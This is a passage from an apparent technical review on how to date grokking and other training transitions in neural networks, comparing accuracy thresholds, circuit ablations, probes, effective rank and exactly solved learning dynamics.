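Composition between heads is too weak a sign to date a working circuit, because a second-layer head can read from a first-layer head before the first-layer head's output is useful. Attention scores are better evidence, but a head can attend to the right place without affecting the model's predictions. The strongest criterion is that the output depends on the circuit, and testing this requires an ablation at every checkpoint. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing an induction head from a finished model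 shows only that the finished model depends on it. It doesn't show that the circuit's formation produced the ability.

Olsson and colleagues tested that stronger claim by changing how the circuit forms. They built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention calculation, so the circuit needed only one layer. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models went through the transition earlier than usual. Since helping the circuit form also made the ability appear earlier, there is good reason to date the ability from the circuit.

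In the modular addition network, excluded loss already provides an ablation at every checkpoint. It shows that from about epoch 1,400 the network relies increasingly on the circuit to answer the training pairs. Its answers to the test pairs stay wrong for thousands more epochs because components left over from memorisation outweigh the circuit's contribution. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those components by hand, keeping only the key frequencies, the network performed better during training than it did intact. So for much of the plateau, the circuit was present, connected and in use on the training data, but it did not yet determine the answers to the test pairs.

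A circuit with many similar parts may have no clear formation date. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments from 2024 in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and their contributions were largely additive. The model's performance changed sharply even though no single head did. To date such a circuit, an analyst would have to choose a threshold for the heads' total contribution, just as with an accuracy curve.

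### Parts that researchers can read before the loss falls

Hindsight is less of a problem when researchers can say before training what parts the mechanism should have. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks with well-known solutions, such as binary addition and searching a graph. On several tasks, the loss barely improved for a long time and then dropped quickly. The networks saw each example only once, so the delay was not due to memorising first and generalising later.

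Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. They use the term "quiet features" for quantities that the probes could predict before the loss dropped. The probes were tested on quantities that a textbook algorithm would calculate along the way, such as the carry bits in addition, and were also applied to a network with random weights as a baseline. Several of these quantities were quiet features, at least at some positions in the sequence. Most of the evidence compares separate runs with different amounts of training, but quiet features also appeared within single runs.

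A probe shows only that a network contains the information. Naidu and colleagues tested whether the networks used it by deleting the direction that each probe had found. In 16-bit addition, deleting the carry raised the loss from almost zero to 0.031, while deleting a random direction made almost no difference. Deleting another readable quantity, the input bit needed for the next digit, had no effect at 16 bits but raised the loss to 0.79 at 32 bits. A probe can therefore read a quantity from a direction that the network doesn't depend on. The network may not use the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

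The networks in the addition tests had already solved the task, with a loss close to zero, before anything was deleted. The results therefore show that the finished networks depended on the carry, but not that networks on the plateau did. Probes can date when a part became readable, but a later ablation cannot establish when the network began using it.

Many quiet features also became harder to read again in the runs with the most training. Naidu and colleagues suggest that those networks may have switched to other representations, though they did not investigate this. If so, an analyst working backwards from the finished network would miss the earlier features because they are no longer there. Probes based on a textbook algorithm avoid that problem, but they can miss the features a network actually uses if it solves the task in a way that no textbook describes.

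### Is there only one mechanism to date?

Modular addition itself has more than one solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and added by rotation, which they call the "clock" algorithm. In the other, attention was fixed so that it could not multiply the two inputs together. That network also placed the numbers on circles but used a different method, the "pizza" algorithm. It takes the point midway between the two inputs and works out which slice of the circle that point lies in. The scores for answer c at one frequency are:

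Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm's scores weak when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues used this pattern to tell the two algorithms apart. They isolated three circles in the second network, and for each one the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel or used solutions that involved no circles.

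This is a serious objection to mechanistic dates, because a measure built for one algorithm could give a misleading date for a network that uses another. Ablations, the usual reply, confirm which frequencies matter but are less good at identifying the algorithm. Restricted loss keeps only waves that depend on a + b, so applying it to a perfect pizza network would replace the extra factor in the pizza formula with its average, 2/π, or about 0.64. The remaining scores would be those of a clock network, reduced by about a third. The ablation might even improve the network's loss, since opposite pairs would no longer get weak scores. The improvement that Nanda and colleagues saw is therefore compatible with either algorithm.

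Their 95% fit is better evidence for the clock, because the clock formula would explain only about 81% of the variance in a perfect pizza network (the square of 2/π, divided by the factor's mean square, ½). Restricted loss keeps what the two algorithms have in common, so an analyst could use it to date the growth of the key frequencies without first deciding between clock and pizza. An analyst could not use it to date the moment when a network began to multiply rather than average.

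Even a measure with the right frequencies could miss part of how the mechanism developed. Zhong and colleagues found that their pizza network had three main circles and three extra ones, arranged so that pairs far apart on a main circle were close together on an extra one. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy and the extra ones only 16.7%. They conjecture that the extra circles formed early to compensate for the main ones' weakness, and that weight decay later made them unimportant. If they are right, a restricted loss based only on the main circles would understate how well the mechanism worked in the middle of training.

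Explanations of this kind can also turn out to be wrong. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes one case. Researchers had proposed that a generalised version of the rotation algorithm also explained how networks learn to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Stander and colleagues then analysed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different circuit. Any date based on the first explanation would have needed to be rechecked.

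McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. In both, a neuron with a given frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows the possible answers to a group, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. They support this with tests on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

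They also prove a bound on how many frequencies such a network needs. For addition modulo 113, the bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of scoring the right answer above every wrong one by a tenth of the right answer's score. This is consistent with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. The bound also suggests that the circuit's completion is a matter of degree, because a network with two strong frequencies is already running the same algorithm with a smaller margin for error.

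If McCracken and colleagues are right, researchers can agree on the abstract algorithm while disagreeing about its details. A dispute over whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm could then invalidate a date for a particular implementation, but not a date for the abstract algorithm.

He et al. also describe a network that adds with waves, but they divide grokking into different stages. They trained a two-layer network on 75% of the input pairs for addition modulo 23, and tracked how well each neuron's input and output waves were in step and how far each neuron had concentrated on a single frequency. In their account, waves at many frequencies are already growing during memorisation. The next stage begins as test loss falls sharply and lasts until about step 10,000. In the final stage, weight decay slowly brings test accuracy up to 100%.

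This account has no long stage in which a circuit forms while test loss stays flat. The total size of the weights also grows during He and colleagues' first stage of generalisation, whereas it shrinks during Nanda and colleagues' circuit formation. The smaller modulus, larger share of training data and simpler network may explain much of these differences. Still, an analyst who used changes in the total size of the weights to detect a forming circuit would have to look for opposite changes in the two networks.

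## How does a solved theory date a transition?

For a few simple networks, researchers can solve the equations that govern training. The solution is a formula for some quantity at every moment of the run, so an analyst can calculate the date of a transition instead of reading it off a noisy curve. These networks are much simpler than the transformer that learns modular addition, but several show the same long plateau followed by a comparatively fast change.

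### A two-layer network with an exact learning curve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the learning dynamics of a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Each output is a weighted sum of hidden values, which are themselves weighted sums of the inputs. A single layer could represent the same functions, but it would learn them differently.

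Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns called modes, each with a size s. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives an example in which the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the outputs are properties such as "can move", and one mode separates the animals from the plants. The network's version of a mode grows from a tiny strength a0 towards s.

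The strength a is the product of two weights, one in each layer. Training changes each weight at a rate proportional to the other weight and to the remaining error, s − a. Growth is therefore slow at first because both weights are tiny, and slow at the end because little error remains. If the two weights start equal, the strength follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The solution is

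a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a0 − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

This is a logistic curve, and here the shape follows from the training rule instead of being an analyst's assumption. Setting a to s/2 gives the midpoint, and setting it to 10% and 90% of s gives the width of the rise:

midpoint = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a0 − 1)

width = (τ/s) × ln 9

With s = 1 and τ = 1,000, the dates are as follows.

| Initial strength a0 | 10% | Midpoint | 90% | Width | Width as a share of the midpoint |
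|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,355 | 3,453 | 4,552 | 2,197 | 64% |
| 0.000001 | 5,809 | 6,908 | 8,006 | 2,197 | 32% |

Making the initial strength a thousand times smaller doubles the wait but doesn't change the length of the rise. In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues write that the transition can be "arbitrarily sharp", which is true only relative to the waiting time. Their text inverts the ratio; the rise divided by the wait goes to zero, not infinity. Smaller initial weights therefore don't help an analyst date the transition to within 100 steps.

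The formula also has no natural onset. While a is small, it doubles about every 347 steps, starting from the first step, so any onset still depends on a chosen level such as 10%.

Solving the equations also doesn't settle which quantity to use to date the transition. In the same exact solution, with a0 = 0.001, each layer's weight reaches half its final value at about step 2,900. The loss from this mode, which is proportional to (s − a)², halves by about step 3,010, and the strength a reaches half its final value at step 3,453.

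A network with several modes goes through several transitions, because larger modes grow sooner. A mode with s = 0.5 and the same initial strength would reach its midpoint at about step 6,210. By contrast, the modes of a single-layer network trained on the same data grow fastest at the start, and all reach their midpoints at about step 690. This network reaches the same final function without a plateau, so a formula can give an exact midpoint for a run that has no transition.

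Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulated networks that started from small random weights, some with a tanh nonlinearity in the hidden layer. The learning curves were close to the predicted ones. They also compared the simulated half-way times with the calculated ones over 100 random starts. They describe the difference as a delay caused by competition between modes and by the nonlinearity. If an analyst's estimate of the initial strength, a0, is wrong by a factor of two, the calculated midpoint is also wrong, by about 347 steps.

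### Grokking as the gap between two crossings

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) solves for the delay between fitting and generalising, which Saxe and colleagues did not do. In its model, which is even simpler than theirs, a one-layer linear "student" learns to copy a fixed linear "teacher" from random inputs drawn from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. The delay depends mainly on λ, the number of input values per example divided by the number of training examples.

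Both losses measure the difference between the student's and the teacher's weights. The test loss counts error in all directions equally, while the training loss counts error in each direction in proportion to how much the training inputs vary along it. Training removes error fastest in the directions where those inputs vary most, so the last error to go is in the directions that the training loss counts least.

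Late in training, according to Levi and colleagues, the two losses fall at nearly the same rate and differ by a nearly constant factor. Ignoring a slowly changing term,

training loss ≈ K e^(−rt)

test loss ≈ c K e^(−rt)

Here r = 4η(1 − √λ)², c = 1/(1 − √λ)², η is the learning rate and K is a constant. The training loss reaches a level L at time ln(K/L)/r, and the test loss reaches it at ln(cK/L)/r. Subtracting one from the other removes both K and L:

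delay ≈ ln(c)/r = ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and there are 1,000 input values and 4,000 training examples, so λ = 0.25. The test loss is then four times the training loss, and both shrink by about 1% per step. The delay is therefore ln(4)/0.01, or about 139 steps.

That figure holds only in the limit of a very strict threshold. Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance, which they set to 0.001 in their main experiments. Accuracy then reaches 95% when the loss falls to a quarter of the tolerance. Solving their fuller loss formulas numerically for this case gives a training crossing at about step 392 and a test crossing at about step 477, a delay of only 85 steps. With a tolerance ten times stricter, both crossings move roughly 180 steps later and the delay grows to about 95. The short formula is therefore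 a poor reference for grading a detector in this example, although the underlying solution is a good one.

The delay grows without limit as λ approaches 1. When λ is above 1, there are fewer examples than input values, so the training data do not vary in some directions. The test loss then levels off at a positive value (1 − 1/λ without weight decay), so it never falls below a strict tolerance.

Levi and colleagues conclude that "nothing particularly interesting is happening" at the threshold. The student reduces the same error in the same way before and after crossing it, so there is no new mechanism whose onset could be dated. A long delay between two accuracy curves is therefore not enough evidence that a new mechanism has formed. Grokking on modular addition is different, because there the network forms a circuit that it lacked before.

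### Smooth loss with an abrupt jump in accuracy

In the linear student, accuracy rises and the loss falls, each over a period of training. In *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, Amir (2026) constructed a more extreme case in which accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% almost instantly while the test loss barely changes.

Amir's network has two training examples, one that it fits quickly and one that it fits slowly. The slow example's target can be small enough that its error contributes little to the training loss, but the test answers depend almost entirely on the slow part. Each test example's classification score changes sign when the slow part is halfway to its target. The scores all change sign at nearly the same time because the fast part, which would otherwise spread out the changes, has almost vanished by then.

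In Amir's notation, the fast and slow parts shrink their errors at rates κf and κs. The jump occurs close to time ln(2)/κs, and the period that contains every change of sign lasts at most about

(1/(2κs)) × e^(−κf ln(2)/(2κs))

Reducing κs delays the jump and shortens it. With κf = 0.002 and κs = 0.0001, and treating one unit of time as a step, accuracy rises from 0% to 100% within about five steps near step 6,931. The test loss (half the mean squared error) falls from 4.70 at the start to 1.17 by the jump, but changes by only about 0.001 during those five steps. It reaches half its starting value at about step 3,430, when accuracy is still 0%.

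The training date in this example is just as sensitive to the rule. Suppose the targets are 1 for the fast example and 0.1 for the slow one. If training counts as finished when the training loss falls to 0.01, it finishes at about step 1,110, and test accuracy jumps almost 6,000 steps later. If the loss must fall to 0.001, training finishes at about step 8,050, after the jump, and the run no longer counts as grokking.

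Amir presents this as an existence result and does not argue that real networks arrange their outputs this way. It is still an extreme case of test examples flipping together, because they flip while the features stay fixed and every part of the network changes smoothly. Amir also proves that training behaviour alone cannot, in general, determine when or whether a network generalises. The same run can generalise to one set of test inputs and fail on another, so anyone giving a date, even an analytic one, has to specify the test distribution.

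### Dates that may not exist

A solved model can also show that a run never reaches a given level. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) defines each date as a hitting time, which is the first moment a quantity reaches a chosen level, or infinity if it never does.

In their model, each example has a class label of +1 or −1. One "core" feature always reveals the label, but its signal is weak. The other features are random noise, which a network can use to fit the training labels but not to classify new examples. The weights on the noise features settle quickly. The core feature's contribution is a product of two weights, so it grows slowly along a logistic curve, as in Saxe and colleagues' network.

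Gning and Dohmatob ran experiments with 400 training examples, 360 noise features and a core signal of 0.01. For these values, their theory predicts that the core contribution follows the same curve as in the earlier example, if it also starts at 0.001 and there is no weight decay, and reaches the half-way point at step 3,453. Test accuracy, which depends on the core contribution relative to the remaining noise weights, is only about 63% at that step.

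The table shows when the network would reach four accuracy targets, calculated from their formula with the same starting value.

| Test accuracy | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3,810 | 4,370 | never |
| 95% | 4,250 | 5,170 | never |
| 99% | 4,420 | 5,750 | never |
| 99.9% | 4,570 | never | never |

With the weaker weight decay, the core contribution levels off at 0.90 and would stay there with more training. That is enough for 99% accuracy, but 99.9% would require about 0.903. The same run therefore has a transition if the threshold is 99% but would serve as a negative control if it is 99.9%.

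When there are almost as many noise features as training examples, a network can learn the core feature without generalising. Gning and Dohmatob show that the core contribution can then approach its full value while weight decay keeps accuracy permanently below the target. An analyst who dated completion from the core feature would report a finished transition in a run that never reaches the accuracy target, and so has no completion date based on behaviour.

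Gning and Dohmatob compared the formula with numerical solutions for finite datasets. Whenever a network reached the target, the time it took agreed with the prediction. They also showed that this kind of grokking does not need weight decay, so a delay cannot always be caused by weight decay removing memorised weights.

### Weak and strong recovery

The next theory comes closer to defining onset and completion mathematically. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied a learner that has to find one unknown direction in N-dimensional space. "Online" means that the learner uses a fresh example at every step and never reuses it.

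The correlation m between the learner's direction and the true one measures progress, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). In N dimensions, a random starting direction has a correlation of about 1/√N. The learner achieves weak recovery when m exceeds a positive threshold that does not shrink as N grows, and strong recovery when m approaches 1. Weak recovery ends the "search" phase and is the closest counterpart to an onset. Strong recovery ends the "descent" phase and corresponds to completion.

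The length of the search depends on the shape of the average loss near m = 0. Ben Arous and colleagues measure this shape with the information exponent k, the order of the first nonzero derivative at that point. The pull towards the true direction is roughly proportional to m^(k−1). With k = 1, the pull is steady from the start. With k = 2, it is proportional to m, so the correlation grows exponentially at first, as Saxe and colleagues' modes do. With k = 3, it is proportional to m², which is extremely weak at the start.

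Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, the search takes about N steps for k = 1, N ln N for k = 2 and N^(k−1) for k of 3 or more. The descent takes at most a constant multiple of N steps. If N = 10,000 and k = 3, the search takes on the order of 100 million steps and the descent on the order of 10,000.

The choice of threshold then hardly matters relative to the length of the search. Defining weak recovery as a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.1 changes the date by at most a constant multiple of N steps, while the search lasts about N² steps. This is an advantage over thresholds on an ordinary accuracy curve, but it is weak for k = 2, where the search is only a logarithmic factor longer than the descent, and absent for k = 1.

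Weak recovery is also defined in the limit as N goes to infinity, so a single run has no exact step at which it occurs. If N = 100, a random direction already has a correlation of about 0.1 with the true one, so a threshold of 0.1 might be met before training begins. The theory doesn't specify a threshold, so an analyst has to choose one well above that starting value.

Because every example is new, the learner has nothing to memorise and cannot grok in the usual sense, where test accuracy rises long after training accuracy. Weak recovery can therefore date the end of a plateau like those in Naidu and colleagues' algorithmic tasks, but not the delay between the two rises in accuracy.

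### The route through statistical physics

Physicists have tried to establish whether grokking is a phase transition in the strict sense. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel treated it as a first-order transition, the kind in which the order parameter jumps. They studied a two-layer network and derived an effective potential, a landscape whose low points are the overall states the network tends to settle into. One low point corresponds to memorising and another to generalising. The generalising state becomes the more stable one as conditions change, such as the strength of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions, for example from weight decay).

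A theory of this kind gives the conditions under which the generalising state becomes more stable than the memorising one. A network could remain in the memorising state after that, just as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Finding the step at which a particular run switches would therefore also require calculating how long the network takes to leave the memorising state.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether there is a transition at all or only a smooth crossover, a change that stays gradual however large the system becomes. They kept one transformer design and varied the modulus p, which they treated as the system's size. Their order parameter measures how strongly the network's internal activity concentrates in its five main directions. The main experiment, on addition, used 13 prime moduli, ten training fractions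 (the share of all input pairs used for training) and 50 random starts for each combination.

The first test uses a ratio calculated from the spread of the order parameter across random starts. If different sizes share a boundary, their plots of this ratio against the training fraction should cross near the same point. They crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39. In a finer follow-up with moduli up to 397, they crossed at about 0.42, and the individual estimates agreed more closely.

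The second test is whether the largest variation between random starts keeps growing with p, as it should at a true transition, or levels off. Bi and colleagues fitted a curve of each kind and compared them using AIC, a score that favours a close fit with few parameters. The growing curve scored better by 11.4 points in the main experiment and 16.8 in the follow-up, which is strong evidence against the levelling curve they tried, but other forms of smooth crossover remain possible. The type of transition is also unsettled. One measure at the largest sizes suggested a first-order jump, but the runs did not split into the two groups that such a jump should produce.

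This result doesn't give a training date either, because Bi and colleagues measured only the final stage of each run. The boundary is also specific to their setup, since Nanda and colleagues' network grokked with only 30% of the pairs. Bi and colleagues trained for at most 40,000 steps, so some networks just below the boundary might have generalised with more time.

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) applied a similar method over the course of training, passing large weight updates between neighbours on an artificial graph and recording how far the resulting cascades spread. The largest cascade grows with the number of weights N roughly as N^D. The exponent D rose from about 0.90 before the jump in accuracy to about 1.20 after it, while random updates gave about 0.99. The point where D crosses 1 looks like a natural date for the transition.

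There are two problems with using it as one. The first is that calculating D requires networks of eight sizes, so no single run has its own D. These networks jumped in accuracy anywhere between epochs 12 and 134, so a value calculated at one epoch mixes networks before and after the change. To get the separate values of 0.90 and 1.20, Wang first divided each run at the epoch of its own jump, so the calculation already used a behavioural date. The second problem is that the task, a logical operation called XOR, has only four possible inputs, and Wang used all four for both training and evaluation. The jump in this experiment is therefore not delayed generalisation, although Wang reports the same pattern for modular addition in a companion study.

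### What is an analytic date true of?

An analytic date applies to the equations and the quantity that someone solved for. In the first example, a mode's strength reaches its midpoint at exactly step 3,453 under Saxe and colleagues' equation. That date is approximately right for a simulated network that nearly meets their conditions, but it is off by about 440 steps for the loss under the same equation. It has no established meaning for a transformer.

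A date calculated by solving the dynamics does not depend on checkpoint spacing, noise or the length of the run, and a second analyst using the same constants will get the same date. However, real grokking runs break most of the assumptions that make the calculation possible.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | What happens in real grokking runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are so small that training is continuous | Saxe and colleagues; Levi and colleagues; Amir; Gning and Dohmatob | Steps have a finite size, and optimisers often rescale the update to each weight |
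| The loss is the squared error | The same four | Many runs use cross-entropy |
| Weights start small and balanced between layers, and modes do not interact | Saxe and colleagues | Random starting weights meet these conditions only roughly, if at all |
| Inputs are uncorrelated or Gaussian | Saxe and colleagues; Levi and colleagues; Gning and Dohmatob | Inputs are pairs of numbers from a finite table |
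| The useful features exist before training | Levi and colleagues; Amir; Gning and Dohmatob | The network has to form them, as with the waves used for modular addition |
| Every example is new | Ben Arous and colleagues | The same training examples return many times |
| The number of dimensions or examples goes to infinity | Ben Arous and colleagues; Levi and colleagues; Gning and Dohmatob | There are often only a few thousand training examples |

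Some of these departures matter less because they can be corrected. Saxe and colleagues' formula gives the shift in the midpoint for a different initial strength, and numerical solutions can replace Levi and colleagues' short formula when the threshold isn't strict enough. There is no similar correction for missing features. If most of the plateau is the time a transformer takes to find useful frequencies, a model that starts with its features in place leaves out the main cause of the delay.

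The solutions are also likely to be more reliable early in a transition than late. Saxe and colleagues note that a tanh network with small weights behaves almost like a linear one, so the formula may describe its early growth well. They do not expect the formula to stay accurate once the weights are large enough for the nonlinearity to matter. For such a network, a calculated 10% crossing is therefore more trustworthy than a calculated 90% crossing.

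Saxe and colleagues state that their solution does not describe networks that begin with substantial knowledge, because the layers may start with unequal strengths and the modes may interact strongly. The solution therefore does not cover further training of an existing language model, where a detector for emergent misalignment would have to work.

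## How far apart do the criteria place the same transition?

No solved theory covers the transformer that learns modular addition, so for that network we can compare only behavioural and mechanistic dates. The best evidence comes from Mehendale and Chopra, who repeated their 29 grokking runs with a checkpoint every 250 steps. They calculated several measures from the same checkpoints, so the differences between the dates come from the criteria rather than the networks.

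### One set of runs, ten dates

Two of the measures are restricted loss, computed with only the circuit's frequencies kept, and excluded loss, computed with those frequencies removed. Another is the effective rank of the matrix that leads into the network's hidden neurons, which falls twice. Strong weight decay first shrinks the random starting weights to about 2% of their size by step 4,000, which lowers the rank whether or not the network later groks. The rank then levels off and falls again with the transition.

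For the remaining measure, Mehendale and Chopra rank a matrix's directions by strength and count how many of the strongest they must keep for the network's outputs to change by no more than 10%. They do this separately for four matrices: the embedding, the matrices that lead into and out of the hidden neurons, and the unembedding, which turns the network's activity into a score for each answer.

The table gives the average date of each event relative to the 95% crossing, with the standard deviation across runs where reported. The next column uses the same averages to date each event from the step at which accuracy reached 50%. The last column applies the averages to a single run that crosses 95% at step 12,000, close to the real average of 11,914.

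| Event | Steps from 95% accuracy | Steps from 50% accuracy | Step in a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss is half-way down | −1,966 ± 647 | −906 | 10,030 |
| Effective rank starts its second fall | −1,888 ± 992 | −828 | 10,110 |
| Test accuracy reaches 50% | −1,060 | 0 | 10,940 |
| Excluded loss is half-way up | −1,026 ± 646 | +34 | 10,970 |
| Directions needed, matrix out of the neurons, half-way down | −957 ± 328 | +103 | 11,040 |
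| Directions needed, matrix into the neurons, half-way down | −862 ± 503 | +198 | 11,140 |
| Directions needed, unembedding, half-way down | −741 ± 375 | +319 | 11,260 |
| Test accuracy reaches 95% | 0 | +1,060 | 12,000 |
| Directions needed, embedding, half-way down | +26 ± 488 | +1,086 | 12,030 |
| Effective rank falls fastest | +905 ± 506 | +1,965 | 12,900 |

At step 9,000 of this typical run, test accuracy is about 16% and the outputs depend on 27 to 53 directions in each matrix. By step 12,000 they depend on 11 to 17, and by step 15,000 on 9 to 14. The ten events in the table span about 2,900 steps, so a detector that fired at step 11,000 would be early relative to some events and late relative to others.

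Not every run follows this order. The effective rank fell fastest after the 95% crossing in 27 of the 29 runs, and the embedding's count had already fallen halfway before the crossing in 11 of them.

### Onset

Most dates in the table are midpoints, and onsets can be much further apart. In the main run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, excluded loss starts to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss starts to fall, because the network relies on the circuit for its training pairs long before the circuit controls its test answers.

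Mehendale and Chopra's measurements of the two losses can't confirm the size of this gap, because they begin 3,000 steps before the 95% crossing. Excluded loss already averaged 4.8 by then, slightly worse than an even guess among 97 answers (4.6), so it must have left its old level at some unknown earlier step.

Some internal measures rise earlier still, but their rise may not be part of the transition. Mehendale and Chopra also measured how strongly the embedding concentrates on a few frequencies, and dated its rise by the first step at which it stood well above a baseline from early training. The rise came a median of 7,625 steps before the 95% crossing when the baseline was the first 2,500 steps, and 5,250 steps before it when the baseline was the first 5,000. The same measure also rose in all seven networks that never grokked, so using it to date the onset would give a date even for runs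 with no transition.

Effective rank gives a much later onset, by an amount that depends on the network. In the transformers, the second fall began when test accuracy averaged 34%. In the simpler networks with one hidden layer, the rank of the first-layer weights started to fall an average of 6,367 steps after the 95% crossing. That fall appears to be a separate event. Mehendale and Chopra continued three of these networks from step 20,000 with different values of a tiny constant in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With the usual value, the rank fell from 115 to 105 by step 100,000. With a value a hundred times larger, it rose slightly to 118. Accuracy stayed at 100% in both cases. For these networks, the "onset of compression" therefore depends more on the optimiser than on when the network learned to add.

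### Midpoint

The criteria agree best on the midpoint. Excluded loss is halfway up only 34 steps after accuracy reaches 50%, and three of the four direction counts are halfway down within about 320 steps. Compared with the point where accuracy crosses 95%, these midpoints all seem to come 700 to 1,000 steps early, mostly because that crossing comes near the end of the rise in accuracy.

The same correction widens the gap for effective rank. The rank falls fastest 905 steps after accuracy crosses 95%, but almost 2,000 steps after accuracy reaches 50%. The steepest point of a curve isn't always its halfway point, but it is fairer to compare it with the middle of the rise in accuracy than with the end.

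Restricted loss reaches its midpoint about 900 steps before accuracy does. This fits the account in which the circuit forms before it controls the answers, but the size of the lead depends on how the midpoint is defined. Mehendale and Chopra measure the fall in restricted loss from its level 3,000 steps before the crossing, when it already averaged 2.09. If they had measured from 4.6, the loss from uniform guessing, the midpoint would have been about 2.3, which the average curve had passed before their measurements began.

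A logarithmic scale makes the date later instead. The half-way point on that scale between 2.09 and the final average of about 0.12 is about 0.5. The average restricted loss reached that level when test accuracy was between 58% and 82%, after the accuracy midpoint. The lead of 900 steps therefore depends on the choice of starting level and scale. A comparison at a single checkpoint is more reliable. Three thousand steps before the crossing, the circuit's frequencies alone gave a loss on the training pairs far lower than guessing would, while the whole network still got about 84% of the test pairs wrong.

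### Completion

The criteria differ most on when the transition ends. Test accuracy is close to 100% soon after it crosses 95%, and the direction counts have nearly settled 3,000 steps later. Excluded loss has no obvious end point in these runs. Its average reaches 16.6 shortly before the crossing, falls to 14.0 afterwards and then rises to 18.4.

Truong describes a study by Sivasankar in which a measure of how well the circuit's frequencies are synchronised reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking, on average. Truong's own measure, the effective rank of the embedding, settles long after grokking. For modular addition, the transition can therefore be complete before grokking by one mechanistic measure and after it by another.

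Truong trained simple two-layer networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed in each run. Truong counts compression as complete once the rank has fallen 90% of the way from its value when accuracy crossed 90% to its final value. The median delay between the accuracy crossing and completion was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. If completion requires 80% of the fall, the delay is about 0.65 times the time taken to generalise, and if it requires 95%, the delay is 1.46 times that time. The delay is at least 10,000 steps with any of these thresholds.

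This seems to conflict with an earlier report by Yunis and colleagues that networks find low-rank solutions at the same time as their test loss drops. Truong presents the delay as a correction to that reading. Both findings could be right if they concern different landmarks. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the rank of one matrix falls fastest within about 1,000 steps of the 95% crossing. That is close by most standards, but a curve that falls fastest near the transition can still take a long time to settle.

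### What changes how much compression is left?

Truong also asked how much of the compression had already happened by the time a network generalised. The answer is a share, calculated from the embedding's rank at the start of training, at the accuracy crossing and at the end:

share done = (starting rank − rank at crossing) / (starting rank − final rank)

For a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm, the share was 0.87. LayerNorm, a common component, rescales the network's activity at each position to a standard mean and spread. When Truong added it and changed nothing else, the share fell to 0.25. If the rank started at 50 and ended at 10, the rank at the crossing would be about 15 without LayerNorm and 40 with it. The simple two-layer network's share was 0.66.

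These figures come from few random starts and runs of up to 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Mehendale and Chopra, whose transformers also lack LayerNorm, provide some support for the plain transformer's figure. In the 14 networks for which they report the fall in the embedding's rank, 78% of that fall, measured from the start of training, had happened by the 95% crossing.

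However, Truong squares the singular values (the strengths of a matrix's directions) before calculating the effective rank, while Mehendale and Chopra do not. A matrix with one singular value of 3 and nine of 1 therefore has an effective rank of 6.0 by Truong's formula and 9.1 by Mehendale and Chopra's.

It is unclear why LayerNorm delays compression. One possible explanation is that it makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, so the network can answer correctly while its embedding still has a high rank. Truong specified a test of this explanation in advance, using a simpler rescaling that gives the same insensitivity but applies only to the embedding. The share was 0.90, similar to the plain transformer's, so Truong rejected the explanation.

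A network can do most of its compression by the crossing and still need tens of thousands of steps to finish, because the last part of the fall can be small and slow. In a larger experiment on one-layer transformers without LayerNorm, the embedding still took a median of about 27,000 steps to settle after generalisation.

The final level can be hard to identify. In some of Truong's simple networks with weak weight decay, the rank was about 22 at generalisation and stayed there for a long time. The overall size of the weights then roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4. An analyst who stopped the run before that fall would have recorded 22 as the final level and dated completion too early. In another setting, the networks reached only about 99% accuracy and their rank stayed near 42 for the whole run, so they had no completion date by this measure.

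### Two uses of "cleanup"

Papers can use the same name for training phases that they date differently. In Nanda et al., "cleanup" includes the sudden improvement on test pairs. He et al. use the word for both of their later stages. Their "rapid feature cleanup" also includes the sharp drop in test loss, but their "slow cleanup" covers only the last small gains, when test accuracy is already close to 100%.

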